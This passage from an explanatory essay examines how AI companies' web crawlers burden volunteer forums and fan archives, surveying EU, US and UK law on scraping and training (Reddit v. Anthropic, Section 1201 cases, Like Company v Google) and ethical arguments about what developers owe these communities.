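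One way to compare links with money is to count the pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor it sends. In Cloudflare's figures for mid-2026, the ratio was about 5 for Google, about 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and below 2,000 for Anthropic, down from 286,000 in January 2025. At these rates, crawling 500,000 pages would bring the map forum about 100,000 visitors from Google, 2,600 from Perplexity, 625 from OpenAI (if its ratio is 800) and somewhat more than 250 from Anthropic.

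These are averages over many kinds of sites, and they probably undercount visitors who come from apps, because apps often don't report where a link was. Still, daan would have to value each of OpenAI's 625 visitors at more than $1.60 to prefer them to the $1,000. That would be a poor trade for a shop, but a forum might accept it because a few of those visitors could become members and answer questions for years.

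Hosting is more useful to a forum with an overloaded server. A developer could pay the hosting bill or keep a copy of the public pages on its own machines and send all its crawlers there. But the forum would then depend on the developer. If the developer lost interest after two years, daan would have to find a new server in a hurry. Members might also suspect that daan could no longer refuse the developer anything.

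Engineering help may be worth more than either. Forty hours of a programmer's time at $75 an hour would cost a developer $3,000, three times what it would pay for the map forum's pages. In that time the programmer could improve the cache, set up rate limits and write a program that produces a bulk download for communities that want one. The improvements would also keep helping the site handle other companies' crawlers. They would help only one site unless they were added to the standard forum software, where thousands of hosts could use them without negotiating.

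Besides any money, Reddit and Stack Overflow mostly received access to OpenAI's models. That may help the two companies build new features, but members who object to AI are unlikely to see it as a benefit. A developer that wants to give something back to a community would do better to ask its members first. The map forum's regulars might want a faster server, while writers at Archive of Our Own might only want their stories kept out of the training data.

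## What the law requires of crawlers

The EU, the US and the UK have no general law on crawling, so a community has to base its complaint on older rules. Copyright law covers the copying of a post, and the copyright usually belongs to the member who wrote it. Contract, trespass and computer-misuse law cover access to the server, so those claims belong mostly to the host.

### The EU's exception for text and data mining

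Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For public web pages, the reservation must be machine-readable. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) sets out the directive's definition of mining, which covers any automated analysis of text and data that generates information such as patterns and correlations. Universities, libraries and museums have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of.

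A forum whose owner has never heard of AI crawlers has therefore left its threads open to mining. Wolters Kluwer's *Third European Court Decision on the General Purpose TDM Exception Is Out* describes a Hungarian case in which a scraper went further and argued that a site had consented by not excluding its bots in robots.txt. A miner hardly needs to argue consent under Article 4, because the owner's failure to object is enough.

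Courts disagree about what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit, for downloading one of his photographs in 2021 while building a dataset of image links and captions. The agency that displayed the photograph had terms of use that forbade automated programs, written in ordinary English. Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, but suggested that a refusal in ordinary language might count as machine-readable if software could understand it. The higher court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but it took a stricter view of the terms because it wasn't convinced that the software of 2021 could act on them.

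Open Future's *LAION Round 2* argues that fully automated mining depends on a shared vocabulary, such as the one the IETF is drafting. The law firm Garrigues thinks the LAION case made the technical requirements for opting out stricter without creating a common standard. The European Commission has consulted on opt-out protocols to address the lack of a standard. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out system but also calls for clear criteria for a valid refusal. For now, a host is much safer using robots.txt than relying on a sentence in the forum's terms.

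Even robots.txt may not be enough if it only names individual crawlers. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court found that news publishers who had refused certain AI crawlers by name had not reserved their rights against another company's crawler. By that reasoning, the map forum's file, which names four user agents, would leave every other developer free to mine the threads. A general refusal of training avoids this problem.

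Under Article 4, it is the rightholder who can refuse, and on a forum that is usually the member, not the host. The regional court in Hamburg was willing to let Kneschke rely on the agency's refusal, so a host can probably refuse for the members, particularly if the forum's terms say so. A European host may also have its own right to refuse, because EU law protects people who invest substantially in assembling a database, and Article 4 lets them opt out too. It is uncertain whether a hobbyist's evenings and a $100 server count as a substantial investment.

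### The AI Act's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, to respect other widely used machine-readable signals, and not to get around effective technical barriers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

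This promise means a regulator can ask whether a company follows robots.txt, which was previously only a courtesy, but it covers only collecting data for training. It doesn't stop ChatGPT-User from opening a page that robots.txt forbids, and it barely addresses datasets that someone else scraped years earlier. The Commission enforces the AI Act, so a forum can complain but can't use the Act to claim its server costs.

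### The first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI training. The first case on the subject to reach it is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini used its news articles. Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun to deliberate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

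Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but he answers them anyway. He thinks Article 4 generally permits training. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) also concludes that Article 4 would authorise training where the owner has not validly opted out. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to refuse. He would also accept a site's terms of use if today's crawlers can reliably interpret them. A language model can read terms that the crawlers of 2021 could not, so the Hamburg ruling may soon be out of date on this point.

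The opinion is stricter about chatbots that fetch an article to answer a question. In Szpunar's view, this can infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot got past a paywall or another effective barrier, or if its answer reuses so much of the article's wording that nobody needs the original. Facts remain free to use, so an assistant could explain in its own words which projection suits Chile, but reciting a story from Archive of Our Own would be harder to defend.

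A forum would also struggle to use the right at issue in this case, which protects press publications. The directive defines these as collections of mainly journalistic writing under a service provider's editorial control, and forum threads meet neither condition. Members would have to rely on ordinary copyright, and it is unclear how much of Szpunar's reasoning would apply to it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. A volunteer forum has even less bargaining power than a press publisher.

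### Fair use in the United States

American law has no opt-out for AI training. A developer that copies posts without permission relies on fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

Two federal judges in California applied this test to AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was highly transformative and therefore fair. He also found it fair for Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has given the deal final approval.

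In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can produce endless competing works and dilute the market for the originals. Alsup had rejected that argument.

In a later appeal, the Third Circuit ruled in 2026 against Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build a competing product. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect to test the reasoning in cases that are.

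None of the three cases fits forum members well. Their posts were on the open web, so a developer that read them there didn't use a pirate library. They also gave their posts away, which makes a lost market hard to prove. Chhabria's dilution argument might help a novelist whose genre fills up with machine-written books, but a member who explains map projections for free has no sales to lose. Members could point to a drop in visits to the forum, though no court has yet treated that as damage to the market for a post.

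Registration is a further obstacle. The author of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing, and generally must have done so before the infringement to claim legal fees or fixed damages, which start at $750 a work. The *Bartz* settlement covered only registered books, and hardly anyone registers forum posts. The office offers a $65 group application for up to 50 short online texts published within three months. A member who wrote ten substantial posts every three months for ten years would need 40 applications, costing $2,600, and could generally claim fixed damages only for infringements after registration.

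Copyright claims can also fail if they are filed after the three-year time limit. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* describes how Anthropic is using this limit against authors who left the settlement. Writers also can't easily share the cost of suing several developers. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a judge told a group of writers to bring separate cases against Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI.

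A takedown notice, which Archive of Our Own used against nyuuzyou's dataset, costs nothing to send and doesn't require copyright registration. However, the sender must have authority from a copyright owner, so hikitoxin's objection that the writers, not the archive, own the stories had some legal basis. If the uploader files a counter-notice, the platform can restore the files after about two weeks unless the owner sues. Notices only work on publicly posted material, so they can't remove works from a private training set.

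### The United Kingdom

British law, as written, is stricter. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copied forum posts in Britain to train a commercial model would normally need permission. In December 2024 the government proposed allowing such copying unless rights holders opt out, as EU law does, and many writers and musicians opposed the change.

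The stricter rule helps only if the copying happened in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place there. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, since the model doesn't store the pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. If a company copies a British fan writer's stories in Virginia, the writer will therefore probably have to argue about fair use under American law.

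### Contract terms and *Reddit v. Anthropic*

Hosts can forbid scraping in their terms of use, but terms bind only those who accept them. Members do so by clicking a button when they register, but a crawler can read public pages without registering, so the host must show that the crawler's operator knew the terms and kept scraping. The terms must also cover the scraping in question. Meta lost a contract claim against the data seller Bright Data in January 2024 because Meta's terms didn't forbid people without an account from scraping public pages.

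American hosts also face preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under a different name. The lyrics site Genius, whose volunteers transcribe songs, suspected Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius had arranged straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern turned up on Google. Songwriters and publishers own the lyrics, so Genius couldn't sue for copyright infringement and sued for breach of its terms instead. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that copyright law preempted the claim. Many forum hosts would be in the same position, with good proof of copying but no copyright to enforce.

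Reddit tried to avoid this problem when it sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping posts to train Claude. It brought five claims under California law, including breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass, but none under copyright law. Vivek Jayaram, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thought Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove.

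In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that she found every claim included an extra element that copyright doesn't cover. Reddit's terms restrict how visitors reach the site and forbid conduct that impairs its servers. Reddit also says it promised to protect its users' privacy, and accuses Anthropic of publicly claiming to honour robots.txt while ignoring it.

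The ruling decided only which court should hear the case. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, observes that the judge wrote as if some facts were established, such as that the user agreement bound Anthropic, when she was relying on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic has yet to answer those allegations at trial. In 2024, another judge in the same federal district dismissed similar claims by X (formerly Twitter), partly because X was trying to control posts that belonged to its users.

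These cases suggest that a host should complain about server load and how the crawler got in, and say as little as possible about copying. This helps a host whose forum keeps crashing, but not members who object to training.

### Trespass and computer misuse

Trespass to chattels, the rule against interfering with someone's belongings, also covers computers. In 2000 a California court used it to stop a price-comparison site from crawling eBay about 100,000 times a day. Those requests were less than 2% of eBay's traffic, but the judge worried that other crawlers would follow. The state's supreme court tightened the rule in 2003, in Intel's case against a former employee who had sent critical emails to its staff. Intel lost because the emails annoyed people but didn't harm the computers. A host now has to show that the crawler impaired its system or threatened to.

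Trespass is one of the few areas of law in which a small host has stronger facts than a large one, because an overloaded forum meets this test better than Reddit might. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited more than 100,000 times, which a company of Reddit's size could handle without anyone noticing. A much smaller number of requests for slow pages can take a volunteer's server offline.

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is less useful. It forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and LinkedIn tried to apply it to hiQ, a company that scraped public profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the law probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can read. But hiQ later lost for breaking LinkedIn's terms of use and accepted a $500,000 judgment. An appeal involving Perplexity reached the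 same court in 2026. A brief in that case from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites newsrooms and academics whose investigations depend on online data.

A login wall strengthens the host's legal position, because a scraper that keeps entering a members-only area after the host has revoked its access may well be breaking the law. The forum therefore gets its best protection against computer misuse by shutting out the public. Even then, a private claim usually requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year. If the map forum's host spent three hours a week fighting bots, valued at $25 an hour, and $100 a month on a second server, the losses would come to $5,100 a year. That would be just over the threshold, provided that the court counted a volunteer's unpaid time.

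### Bypassing a technical protection

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Two federal judges in New York have considered what counts as such a measure.

Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and other sites, argued that OpenAI had broken this rule by ignoring robots.txt. It said GPTBot's activity had jumped on some of its sites even after it blocked the crawler, according to Courthouse News. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim and compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that a crawler can disregard the file without breaking or unlocking anything. Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations about industry practice and changes to GPTBot, but Stein refused (*Opinion & Order*,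 2025). According to Sookman (2025), Stein also held that Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim was preempted. Thompson later decided the opposite for Reddit in California.

The other case, Reddit's lawsuit over posts taken from Google's search results, concerns a real barrier. Reddit says that SerpApi got past SearchGuard, Google's system of CAPTCHAs and browser tests, and that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to answer questions. Reddit (2025) alleges that Perplexity's citations of its posts rose forty-fold after Reddit told Perplexity to stop. In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the claims under Section 1201 proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard can't control access to pages anyone may read, and compared the system to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

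Engelmayer also rejected SerpApi's argument (2026) that Reddit could not sue over posts that belong to its users. The statute lets "any person injured" by a violation bring a claim, and he held that this includes a platform that doesn't own the copyright. Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts itself, had lost a possible licence fee, and had promised members that they could delete what they wrote. SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, complained in SerpApi's press release (2026) that Reddit wants to make money from what people posted freely. That is a fair description, but SerpApi also sells access to those posts, and neither company pays the members.

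Google had already lost a similar case against SerpApi in California because it said too little about its agreements with the owners of the material in its results. Reddit's contract with Google spelled out how Google should protect the posts. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that businesses with clear written licences are in a stronger position. This favours companies that can pay for careful contracts. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) objects that such lawsuits help close off the public web. Neither case has gone to trial, and other courts needn't follow either ruling.

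Robots.txt gives a small forum no help under Section 1201, but a CAPTCHA or Anubis might. The forum can also add a line to its terms in which members authorise the host to protect their posts. However, a scraper that completes Anubis's proof-of-work calculation has done what Anubis requires, so a court might find that it never bypassed anything. The host would have a better argument against a scraper that faked the signs of a human visitor to avoid the test.

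### One volunteer forum and its anonymous visitors

Suppose the map forum's server is in California, and a million requests a day from half a million home connections take it offline every afternoon. These are its possible claims under American law:

| Claim | Who can usually sue | What they must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Members | Someone copied their posts, and it wasn't fair use | Almost no posts are registered |
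| Breach of contract | Host | The crawler's operator accepted the terms and broke them | Anonymous visitors never clicked "I agree" |
| Trespass to chattels | Host | This crawler impaired the server | Many crawlers share the load |
| Computer misuse | Host | Access without authorisation and $5,000 in losses | The pages are public |
| Bypassing a protection | Anyone injured | A real barrier and a way around it | The forum may have no barrier |

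The forum's host can't bring the copyright claim for its members, because it has only a non-exclusive licence to show their posts. American courts also don't let copyright owners transfer the right to sue on its own. Members would have to transfer part of the copyright itself, in writing, and few would want to do that for a lawsuit.

The host first needs to identify a defendant. American courts allow lawsuits against unknown people, and the host could then ask a judge to order internet providers and proxy companies to reveal who sent the requests. Most of the addresses would lead to households that know nothing about the scraping. The proxy company may be abroad, and its customer may have resold the data. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity, a developer at the end of such a chain, argued that merely buying scraped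 data isn't illegal under Section 1201. Judge Engelmayer let the claim continue because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the searches itself. A developer that buys a finished dataset would be harder to sue.

Suppose the host is lucky enough to trace 30,000 of the daily requests, or 3%, to one AI company. The company will reply that the server would have crashed even without its requests. If the forum lost $5,100 that year and the court assigned the company 3% of the losses, the host would win $153. A lawyer charging $300 an hour would cost $60,000 for 200 hours, a modest amount of work for a contested case.

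Section 1201 is the exception to this arithmetic because it allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention and lets the court award legal fees. A thousand proven acts would be worth at least $200,000 if the judge counted each one separately, which might persuade a lawyer to take the case for a share of the winnings. Reddit can pay its lawyers without such an arrangement, and a licence signed to settle a case could be worth far more to it than the damages.

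In much of Europe the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal costs, so a volunteer who sues and fails may owe money to a company such as Google. Members there can complain for free to developers that signed the copyright chapter of the EU code, because those developers promised to name a contact and accept complaints from copyright owners. A member could send such a developer the forum's robots.txt and a log showing that its crawler ignored the file. This would work for a crawler that uses its own name, but the requests to the map forum came from half a million home connections, so a member there couldn't tell whom to write to.

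## What developers owe the communities they draw on

A developer can have duties to a community that no court would enforce. People who argue about AI crawlers mostly appeal to one of five ideas: that publishing a page invites machines to read it, that nobody should push their costs onto others, that people should have a say in how others use their writing, that those who benefit from a shared effort should contribute to it, and that a shared resource needs protection from overuse. These ideas lead to different duties, and a developer can meet some while ignoring others.

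### Publishing as an invitation

People who answer questions on a public forum expect strangers to read the answers and learn from them. Defenders of scraping see no reason why this should change when the reader is a program. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* that the web was meant to be open, without exceptions for technologies people dislike. He uses an AI tool to compare each of his articles with its sources before publication, which involves no model training, but the tool won't open the New York Times or NBC News, probably because of publishers' lawsuits.

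A rule that always required permission would also protect companies from scrutiny. Pluralistic's *How To Think About Scraping* describes how Zechner scraped Austrian grocers' prices and found that some "discounts" were only part of a cycle of rising and falling prices. The grocers would probably have refused permission. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) warns that if robots.txt had legal force, site owners could forbid uses that copyright allows, such as repeating facts.

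These defenders still want limits on crawlers. Masnick thinks some sites can reasonably block training crawlers, and doesn't mind AI companies learning from Techdirt's 80,000 articles as long as they don't take down its servers. EFF hopes automated access will continue, provided it does no damage. It asks operators to have their crawlers follow robots.txt where possible and to state who runs them, their purpose and contact details in the user agent. It also asks operators to give hosts a way to request a slower rate or report a problem.

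Butterick objects in *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”* that people who write for the web often benefit only through human readers. A site run by a language model could pass on everything an author explains without copying a sentence, and the author would still lose those readers. Butterick would call it a rip-off too if a person did this deliberately to replace the original.

An invitation to read a forum doesn't obviously include permission to replace it. Defenders can reply that nobody owns the audience for a fact. A teacher who learns a formula from the Chile thread and explains it to a hundred students also takes some visits away from the forum, and few people would call that unfair. This argument is convincing for one formula, but less convincing for a company that copies every thread and then answers all the questions people used to bring to the forum.

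### Costs pushed onto someone else

In *The Great Scrape*, Herman, who hosts the blogging service Bear, complains that AI companies train on people's writing without permission and, separately, that their scrapers overload servers. Most scrapers did not identify themselves, but in 24 hours Bear's firewall blocked about 500,000 requests from those that did.

Whoever gains from an activity should pay its costs rather than leave them to a bystander. Costs that a developer could easily have avoided are the hardest to excuse. Willison, for instance, sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia page by page when it offers a full set of bulk downloads.

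A developer might answer that every visitor uses some of a host's resources, and that anyone who opens a public site accepts this. One commenter on Masnick's article suspects that the real problem is inefficient software, since engineers worked out long ago how to serve 10,000 visitors at once. A developer could add that its own crawler was harmless and that the forum crashed only because fifty others came on the same day.

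The point about software has some merit, but it assigns the work to the wrong people, because a large company can slow down one crawler far more easily than thousands of volunteers can rewrite their forums. The point about other crawlers is harder to answer, because each operator may believe that it did no harm. One solution is to crawl at a rate the site could tolerate if every crawler did the same. Suppose the map forum's server can build four pages a second and its host wants to keep three for members. If 50 crawlers share the fourth, each may request one page every 50 seconds and would take 289 days to copy 500,000 pages.

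That is slow enough to make a bulk download or a shared crawl attractive. A crawler can't detect how many others are visiting, but it can measure how long pages take to arrive and send requests less often when they slow down.

A developer that crawled this carefully would meet the duty even if every member objected to training.

### Consent and the setting in which people share

Many members object to the use of their writing, even when a crawler puts little load on the site. The strictest version of their view is that a developer must ask each writer first. Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the more flexible idea that anyone who gathers or passes on information should respect the norms of the setting it came from. Public pages can have such norms too.

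Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* lists five things that determine whether a flow of information is appropriate: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. On Archive of Our Own, a writer shares a story with other fans. The story and its notes may reveal much about the writer, and readers understand that they may enjoy and discuss it but not sell it. When a training crawler takes the same story, the recipient and the terms change.

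Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan explain in *Beyond Style* that fan writers often post with some expectation of privacy, even though anyone can read their work. If that work reaches a wider audience, a writer's friends or boss could learn about their sexual preferences or gender identity. Many of these writers are children or young people.

### The Flickr photographs

IBM's use of openly licensed Flickr photographs is a good test of this view because the project had a worthy aim and the licences appeared to allow it. Raicu recounts in *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* that researchers had found that facial recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii got the gender wrong for up to 7% of lighter-skinned women but up to 35% of darker-skinned women. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to help correct such errors. IBM took a million images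 from an existing collection of Flickr photographs and described the faces using ten coding schemes from the scientific literature.

In March 2019, NBC News told some of the photographers that IBM had annotated their pictures with details of facial geometry and skin tone, which surprised and disconcerted them. According to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), IBM said in its defence that the work was for research and would make the technology more accurate. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reports that IBM did not have express consent from the photographers or the people in the pictures.

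IBM offered to remove photographs on request, but a photographer had to send links to them and had no easy way to find out which ones IBM had. Removal also didn't affect copies that IBM had already shared, and about 250 organisations had asked for access. Harvey notes in *Creative Commons Biometrics* that the dataset led to a class action against the company.

The photographers had chosen a licence, but the people in the pictures had not, and a photographer's choice of licence can't be taken as a wedding guest's agreement to face measurement. Nearly everything on Nissenbaum's list had changed: a snapshot for friends and other Flickr users had become biometric data for companies and laboratories. *Changing contexts and intents* (O'Reilly and Loukides, 2019) adds that the context can change even when the data stays where it is. A photograph from 2008, for example, became riskier as facial recognition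 improved.

Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the licences, responded at the time with *Use and Fair Use*. It argues that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance, and that public policy should address those problems. Open Future's *AI Commons* criticises this as passing the responsibility to others. Although no copyright licence can settle how a stranger's face is used, an organisation that encourages millions of people to share their pictures can also warn them about what the licence doesn't cover.

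The best objection to Nissenbaum's view is that it favours what people were already used to. Few people who posted on a forum in 1995 expected search engines to index their posts or archives to keep them for decades, and most people are now glad of both. If every unforeseen use needed new consent, IBM couldn't have used these photographs to reduce errors that mostly affected darker-skinned women.

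Nissenbaum's theory also offers grounds for accepting a new practice if it serves the purpose of the original setting and the people in it. IBM's aim counts in its favour, but it could have looked for volunteers, even if that meant a smaller dataset. Whether a use meets this test also depends on the community. People post map formulas so that others can make better maps, and an assistant that passes on a formula serves that purpose fairly well. A model that writes fan fiction for paying customers does not serve the purpose of a community built on free stories and conversation between fans.

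Asking every writer for consent may be impossible. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan accept this for statistical studies of fan fiction, and doubt that individual consent would be meaningful there, since such studies look for patterns across thousands of stories. A developer could make the same argument about training, although a model may produce fan fiction itself, whereas a study produces a paper about it. Even when asking is difficult, the researchers want anyone planning such a collection of stories to consider the possible harm to the community before going ahead.

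### Whether a host can consent for its members

Asking a forum's host for permission is much easier for a developer than asking thousands of members, and the forum's terms might allow the host to agree for everyone. But a member who accepted those terms in 2009 to ask about map projections wasn't thinking about language models.

A host has a better claim to refuse on members' behalf than to accept. If daan refuses training and the members want it, daan can change the rule later, but if daan accepts and they object, nobody can easily remove their posts from a finished model. Hosts have also often promised to protect members' information. Solove and Hartzog, in *The Great Scrape*, a law article with the same title as Herman's post, argue that such promises are hollow if any scraper can take the data and use it for any purpose.

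A vote would help, but it wouldn't settle everything. Suppose 1,000 people have written for the map forum, and 700 say yes to training, 100 say no and 200 never reply. The majority can't consent for the 100. The host could prepare a file with only the posts of the 700, after removing anything they quote from the other 300. Some threads would then make little sense, which is a loss to the developer but a smaller wrong than treating silence or a lost vote as permission.

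### Fair play

Hosts often complain that AI crawlers are unfair. Techdirt's *Tackling The AI Bots That Threaten To Overwhelm The Open Web* (2025) quotes Weinberg's finding that respondents widely saw ignoring robots.txt as "not playing fair online". The philosophical principle of fair play fits this complaint well. Simmons's *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979) traces its modern form to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote in 1955 that people who limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit.

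John Rawls developed the idea in 1964. In his version, the scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and require some sacrifice from each person. Someone could enjoy the benefits without contributing, because the others would keep the scheme going. Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme owes a fair share of the effort.

A good forum resembles such a scheme. Members search old threads before asking, stay on topic and correct each other's mistakes, while moderators delete spam. This work makes the text a developer collects more useful.

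Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can't create obligations for others by giving them benefits. Suppose your 364 neighbours set up a public address system, and each spends a day playing records and telling stories over it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't owe them a day, because you never asked for the entertainment and might rather go without it than take a turn. A developer could likewise say that it owes a community nothing for its discussions of map projections, because it never asked for them.

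Simmons answers that receiving a benefit differs from accepting it. In his example, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well. Jones opposes the plan and refuses to pay, but then takes water home from the well every night, knowing nobody will miss it. Jones never consented to the scheme, yet he owes a share because he went out of his way to get the benefit.

Developers are much closer to Jones than to the person at the window, because someone has to send a crawler to fetch a forum's posts. Simmons thinks the principle fails to explain why most citizens must obey the law, because they can't avoid benefits such as police patrols without moving away. But any developer can avoid benefiting from the map forum by not crawling it.

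Jones's neighbours have good reason to resent him even though nobody misses the water he takes, so a developer can't justify copying a thread just by protesting that it takes nothing from anyone. The example also counts against a related objection by M. B. E. Smith, who held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, that fairness matters only where somebody gains or loses by a person's conduct.

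The comparison with the many people who read forums for years and never post is more troublesome. They also accept the benefits, yet hardly anyone thinks they owe anything. Part of the answer is that forums exist for readers, so reading without posting is within the rules. Readers also take less than developers do. Simmons suggests that a fair share should be proportionate to the benefit, and a person who takes one formula has taken very little.

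A single forum is also a very small part of what a developer uses, so the developer's share of the forum's costs should be modest. The map forum costs about $5,100 a year to run, including its host's time. If members and other readers get half of the benefit and five developers share the rest equally, each developer owes $510 a year. Fair play therefore supports a contribution to upkeep more clearly than a large fee for the text. Paying towards upkeep also doesn't replace permission, since it gives a developer no right to text that the community has decided to keep for itself.

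### Looking after a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that people shared for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that suited local conditions, and a way for users to change those rules. Users also usually checked that others followed the rules, and punishments started small and grew with repeated or serious violations.

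Crawlers can exhaust a small community's server capacity and its volunteers' patience, even though copying a thread doesn't use it up. If either runs out, developers lose a source along with everyone else. Developers therefore have a duty to keep the source in good condition, and doing so is also in their interest.

Creative Commons has tried to turn this idea into practical rules with CC signals, a project launched in June 2025 and meant to let people who share collections tell AI developers what they expect in return, such as credit. The organization's general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, said in the announcement that a single preference was "inconsequential in the machine age" and that people had to make their demands together.

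Downes objected that these signals had no basis in law and that they turned sharing into a transaction, where people may use something only if they give something back. Others raised similar objections about enforcement with Creative Commons. In its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), Creative Commons accepts that preferences alone do little to shift power. It also concedes that people often read its licences as permission to train AI, an interpretation that follows from the licences' design.

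Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) sets out a new, stricter plan. It makes attribution a requirement instead of a preference, at least where an assistant looks up specific sources to write its answer. Creative Commons also wants AI opt-outs that leave room for preservation and nonprofit research. It is working on a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and similar collections set terms for access, with more conditions for companies that download in bulk and strain the servers. Public interest uses would be exempt. Creative Commons planned to look for pilot users later in 2026.

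Enforceable terms would answer one of Downes's objections but strengthen the other, since an enforceable condition is even more like a transaction. That drawback may be acceptable for an overloaded archive. The exemption for public interest uses is closer to Ostrom's approach than a complete ban would be, because it limits the heaviest users and lets the others continue.

The main weakness of the comparison with Törbel is that the villagers knew each other and couldn't easily leave, whereas someone running a scraper through home connections never has to face the community. If one developer holds back, a competitor may also take its place and leave the forum just as slow. This is a good reason for developers to agree on limits together. Competitors can reach such agreements: in October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised that by 2027 they would follow a common signal for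 refusing training. Competition is therefore a weak excuse for a company that hasn't tried to reach one.

### Whether free AI tools already repay the public

Developers can say that they give something back. Anyone can ask a free assistant about map projections, including a student who would never have found the forum or couldn't read English well enough to follow it. Forum members can use the same assistants. Masnick, whose articles are probably in many training sets, finds an AI tool very useful for editing new ones. If the benefits to the public far outweigh the burdens of crawling, developers might think they owe the communities nothing more.

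But a large total benefit can obscure who pays for it. Suppose a free assistant is worth $100 a year to each of the map forum's 1,000 members, and daan, who hosts the forum, needs a second server for $1,200 a year because of crawlers. The members gain $100,000 in total, but daan ends up $1,100 worse off, not counting the evenings spent on firewall rules. The members could easily compensate daan, but nothing about a free assistant makes that happen.

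A member who refuses to use AI gets even less from the exchange. The company can also withdraw its free tools or start charging for them, while the forum can't take back its posts.

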